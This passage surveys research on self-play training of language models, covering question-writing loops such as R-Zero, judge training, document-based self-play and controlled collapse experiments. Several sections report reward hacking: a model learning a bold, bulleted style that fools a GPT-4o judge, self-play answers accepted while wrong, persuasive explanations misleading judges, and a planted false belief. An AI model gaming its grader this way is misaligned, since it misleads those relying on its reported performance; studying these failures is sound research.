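How long training lasts also depends on the model. He et al. measured this by counting the updates until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. The count is a practical test, but it doesn't explain the differences between models. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when majority answers are reliable.

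### R-Zero and its decline

The methods so far use questions that people wrote. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, had the model write the questions too. Two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, take turns to train. While the proposer trains, the solver stays fixed and answers each proposed mathematics question several times. If $s$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward is

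$$R = \min(s,\,1-s) - \text{repetition penalty}$$

The reward for a question, before the penalty, is 0.5 if half of the answers agree and 0.1 if 90% agree. The proposer then stays fixed and writes a new set of questions. The researchers keep those with 30% to 80% agreement and train the solver to give the majority answer to each.

In Absolute Zero, an interpreter checks each answer, so the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver is right. In R-Zero, the reward depends only on how often the solver's attempts give the same answer. Answers tend to vary when a question is hard, but also when it is badly posed. For example, "A farmer has 12 animals, some chickens and some cows. How many legs do they have?" has no definite answer because it doesn't give the number of each animal. If half of the attempts assume six of each and answer 36, the question earns the highest possible reward.

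Huang, Yu and colleagues report that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points on external mathematics tests and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning. Two later teams ran R-Zero for longer and found that the gains didn't last. In *R-Diverse*, by Li, He and colleagues (2026), the average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1% after three rounds but fell back to 42.9% after five. A model twice the size lost less of its gain, rising from 49.2% to a peak of 54.7% and then falling to 53.1%. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller model for ten rounds. It ended at 34.6%, below the 46.2% they measured before training.

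The two teams measured different starting scores for the same model on the same seven tests. If the model starts at 46.2% instead of 42.6%, R-Zero's best gain shrinks to 2.9 points. Much of the reported gain may depend on how the researchers prompted and scored the base model.

Li, Huang and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check R-Zero's questions. It judged 76.5% of them valid in round one but only 39.5% in round five. Filtering by agreement lowered the round-five share further, to 27.6%, because ambiguous questions tend to split the vote. By round ten, the majority answer, which served as the answer key, was right on just 2% of the valid questions.

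To test whether invalid questions lower the solver's performance, the researchers trained it on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained repaired versions of them. The solver scored 46.5% after training on the first set and 49.9% after training on the second. This is good evidence that invalid questions contribute to the decline, although it can't show that they account for all of it.

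The questions also became repetitive. R-Zero's repetition penalty groups questions by shared wording, so the proposer can avoid it by rephrasing a question or changing the numbers. In round five, three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample of the training data, and the penalty had split the largest type into 22 groups.

### Attempts to stop the decline

R-Diverse reduces the proposer's reward when a new question resembles questions from earlier rounds. It measures resemblance by how the questions are solved rather than how they are worded. One additional model turns each question into a short program, and another turns the program into a list of numbers for comparison. R-Diverse also returns some older questions to the solver's training set so that the solver can still solve them.

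With these changes, the average rose to 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five. Without the memory, it reached only 49.6%. The share of new questions repeating earlier ones, as measured using GPT-4o, fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse but rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, directs the proposer toward neglected topics. The method, Prism, divides mathematics into 128 regions by grouping similar problems from the MATH training set. It then multiplies the reward for a question's difficulty by

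$$1 + 5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}$$

where $n_c$ is a running count of questions in the same region and $\bar n$ is the average count over all regions. The multiplier is 6 for a region with no recent questions, about 2.8 for an average one and about 1.7 for one with twice the average. The difficulty reward itself peaks at 75% agreement instead of R-Zero's 50%, which may also make the majority answers more reliable. Each round starts with a new proposer copied from the latest solver.

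Prism scored higher than five other self-training methods on six of seven external mathematics tests. It scored 3.98 points higher than R-Zero on the AMC contest and 3.68 points higher on Minerva Math. Mishra acknowledges that the method uses some human data, since its map of topics comes from the MATH dataset.

*Questioning the Questions* adds a check on whether a question makes sense. Li, Huang and colleagues first trained the solver on questions labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, so that it would reply "INVALID" to a bad question. In their method, R-Quest, the proposer earns a negative reward if more than half of the solver's replies are "INVALID". A fixed copy of the base model also compares each new question with eight others from the same batch, and the proposer earns nothing for difficulty if any of them is essentially the same task. If a fraction $p$ of the batch shares the question's type,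 the chance of passing is about $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% when $p$ is 10% and 6% when it is 30%. Doubling the number of comparisons made the questions more varied but the solver worse, possibly because it also blocked harder versions of familiar tasks.

The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on the same seven mathematics tests. The second team compared R-Diverse with the other methods only over the first five rounds.

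| Method | Measured by | Before training | Best average | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Li, He and colleagues | 42.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% (round 5) |
| R-Diverse | Li, He and colleagues | 42.6% | 52.6% | 52.6% (round 5) |
| R-Zero | Li, Huang and colleagues | 46.2% | 49.1% | 34.6% (round 10) |
| R-Diverse | Li, Huang and colleagues | 46.2% | 49.8% | not reported |
| R-Quest | Li, Huang and colleagues | 46.2% | 51.9% | 51.9% (round 10) |

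R-Diverse gained 10 points in its own team's tests but only 3.7 in the other team's. R-Quest has the best record over many rounds, and in every round it scored above R-Zero's peak. Its performance eventually collapsed when the researchers removed the validity check, and declined more mildly when they removed the comparison between questions.

R-Quest made most of its gain by round five, when its best score was 51.6%, so the later rounds mainly show that it can avoid decline. Its judgments also remained unreliable. In round ten the solver recognised 86% of the invalid questions in a separate test, but its overall accuracy implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. The majority answer was right on about 55% of the valid questions the solver was given, much better than R-Zero's 2% but still too low for a reliable answer key.

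### Grading open-ended answers

Voting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same, so it can't judge an essay or a piece of advice. Self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, grade their own responses instead. According to *Dr. Zero* (2026), the model's judgments of its own outputs become the preference data for its next round of training. Typically, the model learns to favour its highest-rated response to a prompt over its lowest-rated one. If the model overrates a certain style, training will make it use that style more.

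*References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) tested the effect of showing the judge a reference answer while it graded the model's responses. Models trained this way scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard, two outside tests of general responses, than models that improved themselves without references. Self-training without references still did roughly 14 points better than ordinary imitation training. However, both tests use a language model to compare responses, so they are a less independent check than a mathematics test with known answers.

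*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also uses no supply of prompts, and trains a model through a competitive game against itself. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved on outside tests of instruction-following, mathematics and programming. The judge stays fixed, and in *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) expect this to limit progress. Once the solver's responses differ only in ways that the judge can't recognise, the solver can no longer learn from the rewards which response is better.

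J-Zero therefore trains the judge too. The proposer earns more when the judge gives the solver's responses low scores, and the solver earns more when they get high scores. If the judge learned from its own ratings, it would only reinforce its biases, so Chu and colleagues give it pairs of responses in which one is probably better because of how the models produced it:

- The solver's response should be better than the proposer's response to the same task, because only the solver has trained to respond well.
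- A response that the models build by splitting the task into parts and combining the solutions should be better than one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

Let $J(y)$ be the judge's score for response $y$. Training adjusts the judge to reduce

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(J(y^+)-J(y^-))}}$$

where $y^+$ is the supposedly better response. The fraction is the probability that the judge prefers $y^+$. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%, so training widens the lead.

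J-Zero beat earlier self-training methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the other methods began to decline after two. The scores come from outside benchmarks, and a version with a fixed judge did worse, which supports training the judge. But the judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, so the "zero data" in the title leaves out what that model had already learned about good responses. The assumptions about the pairs also hold only on average. Combining solutions to several parts tends to produce a more complete response, and a judge could learn to prefer completeness even where a short answer would be better.

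### Answers that persuade the judge

An explanation can make a wrong answer look right even if nobody wrote it to deceive. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that can judge answers about images as well as text. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the judges rejected it 12.7 percentage points less often on average. Explanations written to persuade had almost the same effect, 12.5 points. Of the answers a judge had called definitely incorrect, more than a third passed with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with an explanation that gave no support. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became stricter instead.

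Reinforcement learning can train a model to exploit such a weakness, because it reinforces whatever earns a reward. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a case where this happened by accident while GPT-4o was grading a small model's answers to factual questions. After about 400 updates, the model's judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned a style with headings, bullet points and bold text that the judge accepted. Three other models trained with the same kind of reward looked normal, so this failure may depend on whether a model comes across such a style by chance.

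The same thing can happen when a model trains against its own judgments and the judge has no reference answer. In self-play on GSM8K school mathematics, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually right stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers, and a strict panel of three judges still accepted 55% of them.

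The most effective change was to make the judge commit to its own answer before it used the one it had to grade. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, down from 72%, and this rate stayed close to zero when its judgments served as the training reward. But a judge that has to solve the problem first can help only with problems it can solve. School mathematics is easy for current models, so this result doesn't show that the method would work on problems beyond the judge's ability.

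## Self-play on documents and reading comprehension

When a question is about a document, a model can look up the answer in the text instead of relying on memory. But a program can't fully mark the answers. One answer might say that a character left town out of shame and another that she couldn't face her neighbours, and a program that compares the words will treat these as different. Researchers either use only questions with short, fixed answers or have a model decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

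New documents also contain information the model doesn't have, so it can learn new facts from them. The weak point is the answer key, which will be wrong if the model writing the question misreads the passage, even if the passage is correct.

### Early work with machine-written questions

Researchers trained models on machine-written reading questions well before the current self-play systems. Much of this work used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which people wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a phrase copied from the passage, so a program can grade it.

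In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019), Alberti, Andor and colleagues trained three models on human-written questions and used them to produce millions more. The first model picks a phrase from a new passage as the answer, the second writes a question for it, and the third answers that question from the passage. The question and answer go into the training data only if the third model's answer matches the original phrase. In one case, the passage said that Boston took part in the first modern World Series in 1903. The first model picked "1903", the second wrote a question asking when the Red Sox first went to the World Series, and the third answered "1903", so the pair was kept.

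This check, called round-trip consistency, is quite a weak filter. When the researchers inspected examples by hand, 39% of the 46 that had passed were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed. About 30% of the SQuAD-style examples passed in one run. If the inspected examples are typical, the filter let through more bad examples than good ones and threw away about half of the good ones. Even so, training on 50 million machine-written examples before the human-written ones raised the share of exactly matching answers from 82.6% to 85.1% on SQuAD2, a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage can't answer.

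A model can also accept a bad question because it makes the same mistake as the question writer. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) proposes checking the questions with a different and preferably stronger model than the one that will learn from them, which should make shared mistakes less likely.

Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, showed that machine-written questions could replace human-written ones in the final training stage. A model trained on 19.9 million machine-written questions exactly matched the reference answer on 88.4% of questions in the original SQuAD, compared with 87.7% for the same model trained on the 87,599 human-written questions. The score was the same when another language model wrote the passages as well as the questions.

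The machine-written questions did better because there were more of them. In a smaller test, Puri and colleagues had models write one question for each human-chosen answer. Questions from their largest model, with 8.3 billion weights, led to a score of 84.9%, while the same number of human questions led to 86.3%. The fully synthetic version still relied on human data, because the models that wrote and checked the questions had learned from SQuAD's human examples. Puri and colleagues describe this version as having no human supervision, which is true only of the last stage. Choosing answers like those SQuAD's annotators chose raised the score by as much as 19.8 points, so part of what a model learns this way is what the test tends to ask.

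### How SPELL works

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, built a self-play loop for long documents. One language model plays three roles. A proposer (the paper's "questioner") writes questions with reference answers, a solver (the "responder") answers them, and a verifier judges whether the solver's answer means the same as the reference answer. Each round has five steps:

1. The proposer reads five documents from a group on related topics and writes a question with a short answer. After the first round it also sees up to three recent questions that the solver could answer, along with their documents, and the prompt asks for a harder one.
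2. The solver tries the question without any documents. If it succeeds, the question doesn't require reading, so the program discards it and gives the proposer a reward of −0.5.
3. The solver receives the whole group of documents, including some that the proposer didn't see, and answers eight times.
4. The verifier compares each answer with the reference answer eight times and takes a majority vote. An answer counts as correct if it wins the vote or contains the exact reference answer.
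5. Training updates the model in all three roles at once.

The filter in the second step is rough because the solver gets only one try. It will discard some good questions, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and it will keep some questions that the model could often answer from memory. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the filter lowered the average score by 1.0 point.

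If $s$ is the share of the solver's answers that count as correct, the proposer's reward for a valid question is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

except that it is zero when $s$ is 0 or 1. Solve rates of 4/8, 6/8 and 7/8 earn 1, 0.32 and 0.08. The formula is symmetric, so a question that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts also earns 0.08, whereas Absolute Zero's formula would give it 0.875. Yang and colleagues prefer the steeper curve partly because a question with a wrong reference answer usually has a solve rate near 0 or 1 and so earns little. But an ambiguous question can still earn the full reward, as in R-Zero.

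SPELL doesn't separately check that the reference answer is right. The verifier isn't given the documents, so it can't detect a misreading that the proposer and the solver share.

In early trials, the researchers found that every role could go wrong:

- Without a record of earlier questions, the proposer kept asking similar, trivial questions about the same document.
- When the solver could earn a reward for any part of the reference answer, it learned to write short phrases such as "The answer is". The researchers then required the complete reference answer.
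- The verifier's reward is for agreeing with its own majority vote. When this was its only guide, it eventually accepted every answer. The researchers therefore favour training examples on which the vote agrees with an exact comparison of the words, and limit the number on which it doesn't.

### What SPELL improved

Yang and colleagues tested 12 models on six sets of questions about long documents. Most of the questions require combining facts from several places, and one set is about financial reports. The table shows average scores with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model on about 3,000 questions that a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had written about the same documents.

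| Model | Before training | Stronger model's questions | SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.7 | 40.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.3 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.0 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.2 | 45.9 | 47.2 |

SPELL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 13.9 points, enough to pass the assistant version of the same model (38.2), but training on the stronger model's questions worked just as well. The larger models did somewhat better with SPELL than with those questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model's questions being a fixed set, which can't become harder as the model in training improves.

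The comparison isn't a clean test of that explanation, because the two methods also grade answers differently. SPELL has a verifier that can accept a paraphrase, while training on the stronger model's questions rewarded only answers that contained the exact reference answer. Without the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with SPELL scored 44.0, below the 45.9 it reached when trained on the stronger model's questions. SPELL's advantage therefore depended on the verifier, at least for this model.

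The proposer still has to be trained. With a fixed proposer, the same model scored 42.6 instead of 47.2, and the questions stopped getting harder, as measured with an outside model.

Some of the improvement probably isn't specific to reading. After training with SPELL, Qwen2.5-7B's score also rose from 35.4% to 42.4% on six tests without long documents, five of them in mathematics. Part of this gain may come from better general habits of answering, as with the base models in SPIRAL. Models that already reasoned at length gained less from SPELL.

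Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, one of these reasoning models, gained only 2.0 points on average, so a single attempt was not much more reliable. With inputs of up to 100,000 tokens, however, its pass@8, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, rose from 66.9 to 74.5. Training on the stronger model's questions raised its pass@8 only to 68.1. More varied guessing could explain part of the 7.6-point gain, since eight random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 90% of the time. But only one of the six tests is multiple-choice, so guessing can't easily account for the whole gain.

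### Hiding the document from the solver

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents to improve reasoning and recall rather than reading. Only the proposer sees the document, which supplies the topic and the answer, and the solver has to answer without it. All the questions are either multiple-choice or have a short answer such as a number, so a program can mark the answers.

One document in the experiment gave the sizes of the Sun and the Moon and the distance to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer simply asked for the diameter of the Moon, which a solver either remembers or doesn't. Later it described an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star in an eclipse, gave the size and distance of the moon and said that the star was as large as the Sun. The solver had to find the distance to the star. The moon and the star must look equally large, so their diameters have to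 be in the same proportion as their distances:

$$\frac{3{,}475}{374{,}000} = \frac{1{,}391{,}000}{d}$$

This gives about 149.7 million km, close to the document's figure of 149.6 million for the Sun. A solver that recalls the Sun's diameter can work this out without the document.

SPICE also rewards questions that the solver gets right half the time, but less strictly than SPELL. A solve rate of 6/8 earns a reward of 0.82, and 7/8 earns 0.37. Both the proposer and the solver improved during training. The solver from update 200 correctly answered 55% of the questions written by the proposer from the same update, but only 35% of those written by the final proposer. The final solver correctly answered 85% of the questions from update 200.

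SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8% to 44.9%. With a fixed proposer of 32 billion parameters, the same model reached only 43.0%, so training the proposer helped more than using a larger one. In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. Documents therefore account for about 3 of the 8 points gained in that comparison, and self-play without them accounts for the other 5.

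The choice of documents affected what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4% in mathematics and 29.8% in general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4% and 37.0%. This difference is better evidence than the overall gain that the content of the documents matters, because the overall gain could partly come from practice at answering test questions.

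*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prepared collection of documents with the open web. The system starts from a subject such as mathematics, divides it into narrower and narrower topics, and searches the web for pages on them. The proposer and solver then work as in SPICE.

To choose a topic, WIST looks at its last five results. A result counts as useful if the solver answered the question correctly in three to five of eight attempts. With $a$ useful results and $b$ others, the program draws a random score between 0 and 1 from the distribution

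$$\text{Beta}(1+a,\;1+b)$$

and picks the topic with the highest score. A topic with four useful results out of five has an average score of 5/7, or 0.71, and one that the program has never tried has an average of 0.5. In a choice between these two, the new topic wins 29% of the time, so the program mostly returns to productive topics but keeps trying others. This worked better than choosing topics at random.

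The table shows how the two teams scored Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 11 tests.

| Method | Measured by Liu, Jin and colleagues | Measured by Li, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8% | 33.3% |
| R-Zero, no documents | 39.5% | 40.6% |
| Absolute Zero, programs only | 40.7% | not reported |
| SPICE | 44.9% | 41.8% |
| WIST | not reported | 43.1% |

SPICE beat R-Zero by 5.4 points in its own team's tests but by only 1.2 in the WIST team's. One reason may be that the WIST team gave SPICE only mathematical documents. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because SPICE still scored 43.2% in its own team's tests when given only mathematical documents. The benefit of documents over pure self-play is therefore uncertain, and may be small on tests mostly about mathematics.

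Documents may help more in subjects that depend on facts. When Li, Li and colleagues set the subject to medicine, the average score on three medical tests rose by 14.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 10.0 for the 14-billion-weight version, but only 1.8 for the 4-billion-weight one. They think small models handle the open web's noise badly. For the smallest model they tested, with 3 billion weights, SPICE's prepared collection gave slightly better results than the open web.

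### Questions that need a search

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to find answers with a search engine. The proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. The solver must find the answer through its own searches. The proposer's reward is the share of the solver's attempts that fail, so its easiest strategy would be to write unanswerable questions.

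To prevent this, the solver first has to answer each question from the pages the proposer found, without searching. This is round-trip consistency again, with search results in place of a passage. The proposer could still get a bad question past this check by finding pages about five people and asking which of them was born first. That is easy to answer from the five pages but hopeless with the whole encyclopedia to search. The researchers therefore add four unrelated pages to the check, which makes such questions more likely to fail. On the simpler of two groups of tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 60.0% with the full check, 58.5% without the unrelated pages and 49.5% without any check.

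Training both roles was important here too. Across seven tests, the same model rose from 41.5% to 49.5% with full self-play but only to 44.2% when the proposer stayed fixed. The solver soon answered about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions, and its scores on outside tests then began to fall.

The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, improved much more, from 22.3% to 48.7%. But the assistant version already scored 41.5% before self-play, so about 19 of those 26 points only matched the gain from ordinary assistant training. Search-R1-7B, which was already trained for search, gained 1.8 points. The method also uses human data, because the answers given to the proposer come from public training sets.

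### Study notes

The solver in SPELL can consult the text while it answers. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces SEAL, a form of bootstrapping in which a model writes its own study notes on a passage and trains on them. The aim is for the model to absorb the passage into its weights so that it can answer questions about it later without the text.

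Given a SQuAD passage, the model writes several sets of notes, usually lists of what the passage implies. The researchers train a separate copy of the model on each set and test the copies on SQuAD's questions about the passage. They then train the original model to write notes like the set that scored best. The reward therefore measures how much a copy learned from the notes rather than how good they look.

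Accuracy without the passage rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, slightly more than with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. This is good evidence that a model can learn to write material that suits its own training. The model still needs human questions and answers to learn this, but it can then write notes on passages that have no questions. The researchers also chose the form of the notes. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) instead has the model write its own instructions for what the notes should contain.

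### Debates about a story

Self-play can also help a judge answer questions about a text it hasn't read. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model read the story. One argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, and each replied to the other's opening argument. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted.

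A debater's reward is the judge's confidence in its side, so training doesn't use the correct answer. After the debaters trained through self-play, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often. A model trained to persuade the judge with no opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge did not become more accurate. Competition therefore seems to reduce the problem of persuasive wrong answers, probably because the opponent has read the same story and can quote the parts that contradict a false claim.

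Much of the advantage may come from reading both sides rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. When the judge read two one-sided arguments together, one for each answer, its accuracy came close to that in debates, but that accuracy did not improve as the models became more persuasive. The experiment measures only the judge's accuracy, not whether the debaters got better at understanding stories.

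### Comparison with human readers

None of these papers reports a model outperforming skilled human readers on a reading test. The closest result is from 2019, when a combination of six models by Alberti and colleagues exactly matched the reference answers to 86.7% of SQuAD2's test questions, compared with 86.8% for humans. On a measure that gives credit for partial matches, the models scored 89.1 and humans scored 89.5. The human scores come from annotators, so even a higher result would not have shown that the models read better than experts.

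The SPELL experiments have no useful human baseline for long documents. Yang and colleagues cite a human accuracy of 25.1% on very long questions from LongBench-V2, the multiple-choice test among their benchmarks. One of their models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, reached 48.7% on LongBench-V2 after self-play. The two figures don't cover the same questions, and a person would get about 25.1% by guessing, so beating that score is weak evidence of skilled reading.

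## Controlled experiments on how self-training loops fail

A falling score shows that a self-training loop has failed, but not which part caused the failure. R-Zero's decline, for example, came with invalid questions, wrong answer keys and repetitive topics at once. To find causes, some researchers have changed one part of a loop at a time, or planted a known error in a model and checked whether training removed it.

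### Filtering the tasks

*Survive or Collapse* separates two design choices in self-play: which proposed tasks enter the training data, and how to reward the answers. The task was the deduction task from Absolute Zero, predicting what a short Python program prints. One model with 4 billion weights, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both roles. The researchers varied three things:

- *The filter.* With the filter on, a program has to pass the same check as in Absolute Zero: it must run without an error and print the same output twice. With the filter off, any program in the right format gets in.
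- *The solver's reward.* The solver earns 1 for matching the computer's output, or it earns a self-consistency reward, the share of its 16 answers that agree.
- *The proposer's reward.* The proposer earns the share of the solver's attempts that fail. The answer key for this is either the computer's output or the output that the proposer itself claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a much simpler language, with 15 operations on two whole numbers. Every valid program in it prints one whole number, the same one each time it runs. The table shows accuracy on separate test questions.

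| Filter | Solver rewarded for | Proposer's answer key | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct answers | Computer's output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Computer's output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Correct answers | Computer's output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Correct answers | Proposer's claim | 0.6% | 58% |
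| Off | Agreement | Computer's output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the model learned with the filter and collapsed without it under every reward. The test in the simple language had only 150 questions, so gains of 7 to 10 points there are weak evidence of learning, but a fall from 53% to 18% is far too large to be chance.

### Two routes to collapse

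A solver rewarded for agreement can collapse on any kind of task, because it earns the most reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. Once all 16 answers agree, GRPO gives no signal to correct a wrong one. In Python, the gap between the solver's average agreement and its accuracy grew to nearly 100 percentage points within about 200 updates. With the filter on, the gap stayed near zero.

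A solver rewarded for correct answers failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the training data filled with Python programs that have no fixed output, such as a program that prints a set of words and may order them differently each time it runs. The reward then no longer depended on whether the solver had understood the program. The proposer's reward probably made this worse, because nearly every attempt at such a program fails. In the simple language, which can't produce ambiguous outputs, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed close to their starting accuracy.

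The researchers probably go too far in concluding that a strict filter is enough to keep self-play stable, whatever the reward. Their runs lasted at most 700 updates, and Shafayat and colleagues saw agreement rewards collapse on contest problems written by people, nearly all of which should have had definite answers. The same collapse occurred in experiments by He and colleagues, in one case only after about 1,000 updates. A filter may therefore delay this kind of collapse without always preventing it. It also can't catch every useless task, because Bailey and colleagues' proposer learned to write theorems joined by "or" that were valid statements a computer could check.

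Surprisingly, with no filter and a solver rewarded for agreement, the loop collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the computer's real output than when it used the proposer's own claim. The researchers attribute this to the better-informed proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs. The solver's answers to these programs converge quickly, but on a wrong answer, because nothing rewards the right one.

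This explanation is tentative because it rests on a comparison of two runs, and the same paper says elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs, which seems to count against it. In the simple language, the run with the better-informed proposer also ended with higher accuracy, 38% compared with 18%. With the filter on, the same pair of rewards reached 67% in Python, so a well-informed proposer isn't harmful in itself.

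### When the filter leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so the researchers also tested one that admitted each failed program with a fixed probability. If half of the proposed programs fail the check and the filter admits 40% of those, then 29% of the admitted programs are failed ones. In these runs, the solver earned its reward by matching whatever answer the proposer claimed was correct.

At a leak of 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 16 to 44 points, but test accuracy stayed at 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% at a leak of 20%, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. In the 40% run, the average over a broader mix of tests was 33%, slightly above its starting value of 31%. Anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse, whereas the gap on the training tasks had already widened at a leak of 5%.

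The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 updates and then let it leak at 5%. After 500 updates, the model's accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% under a strict filter. But the run that leaked at 5% from the start had done well, so either a late leak is worse than an early one or single runs vary a lot.

The strict filter prevented collapse but did not sustain improvement. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data. In the run that based the reward on correct answers, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 updates, then more slowly while the solver reused older tasks, and stopped rising after about 440 updates.

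### Loss of variety

A loop can also stall because the model's outputs become too similar. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of choosing $a$ next. Two equally likely words give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tracked this quantity while training Absolute Zero models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

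Entropy fell in both models, more in the solver's answers than in the proposer's tasks. It fell more slowly in the smaller model when the proposer wasn't trained. Chae and colleagues suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on one set of weights. However, several systems described earlier learned less when the proposer wasn't trained. Chae and colleagues also changed the proposer's reward so that it peaked at a solve rate of 50%, as in R-Zero. This made little difference to entropy and lowered accuracy by about 2%, which could easily be chance. The result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the proposer's reward contributed relatively little to Absolute Zero's gains.

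The proposer's tasks can lose variety without an obvious sign. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that most of this narrowing in R-Zero happened between the first and second rounds. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat because the proposer kept rephrasing the same few kinds of question. To stop it from relying on fixed phrases, they block a random part of its vocabulary, chosen anew for each batch.

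In the 8-billion-weight model, ordinary R-Zero barely raised the solver's average on six mathematics tests, from 38.9% before training to 39.4%. Forbidding a quarter of the vocabulary raised it to 43.8%. In the 4-billion-weight model, forbidding 15% raised the average by one point, and forbidding 25% lowered it by nearly two.

Dineen and colleagues then tested the questions separately from the loop. They took the final questions from the two larger runs, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained new 4-billion-weight models on them. Training on questions from the run with the restricted vocabulary gave an average score of 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for questions from the other run. This suggests that the questions themselves were better, although some of the tests have only 30 problems.

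A simpler remedy is to show the proposer more human examples. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, generated 1,000 questions in each of several ways and estimated how many distinct types each set contained. Without examples, GPT-5.5's questions fell into about 11 types. Drawing on a whole collection of human-written instructions raised the number to 29. But they tested only prompting and did not train a solver on the questions.

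### False beliefs in the answer key

A task can have the wrong answer key even if it is varied, valid and unambiguous. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "less than n". If the prices are 4, 7, 7 and 9, three of them are at most 7, but a model that makes this mistake counts only one. After fine-tuning, the models gave the mistaken answer in 92% or 75% of samples, depending on how strongly the researchers had trained them to misread the phrase.

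The model then trained on tasks it wrote itself. Each task had a one-sentence description of a calculation, a program to carry it out, and an input. As the solver, the model saw only the description and the input, and attempted each task eight times. It trained on its successful attempts at tasks it solved one to seven times.

The researchers compared two sources for the answer key. When the key came from running the model's own program, 0% to 3% of answers were correct after three rounds in all four runs. When a copy of the model from before the planting wrote the program, the share rose to 23%, 28%, 29% and 58%. The best run continued to six rounds and reached 88%.

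Running a program shows what it does, but not whether it does what the description asks. In the first round with the more strongly planted belief, the model's own programs gave the mistaken count on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. The filter in *Survive or Collapse* would presumably have admitted these programs, since they ran without errors and had fixed outputs. The result is partly built into the experiment, because planting the belief had taught the model to write such programs. But the risk is real for any system in which one model writes both the question and the program that answers it.

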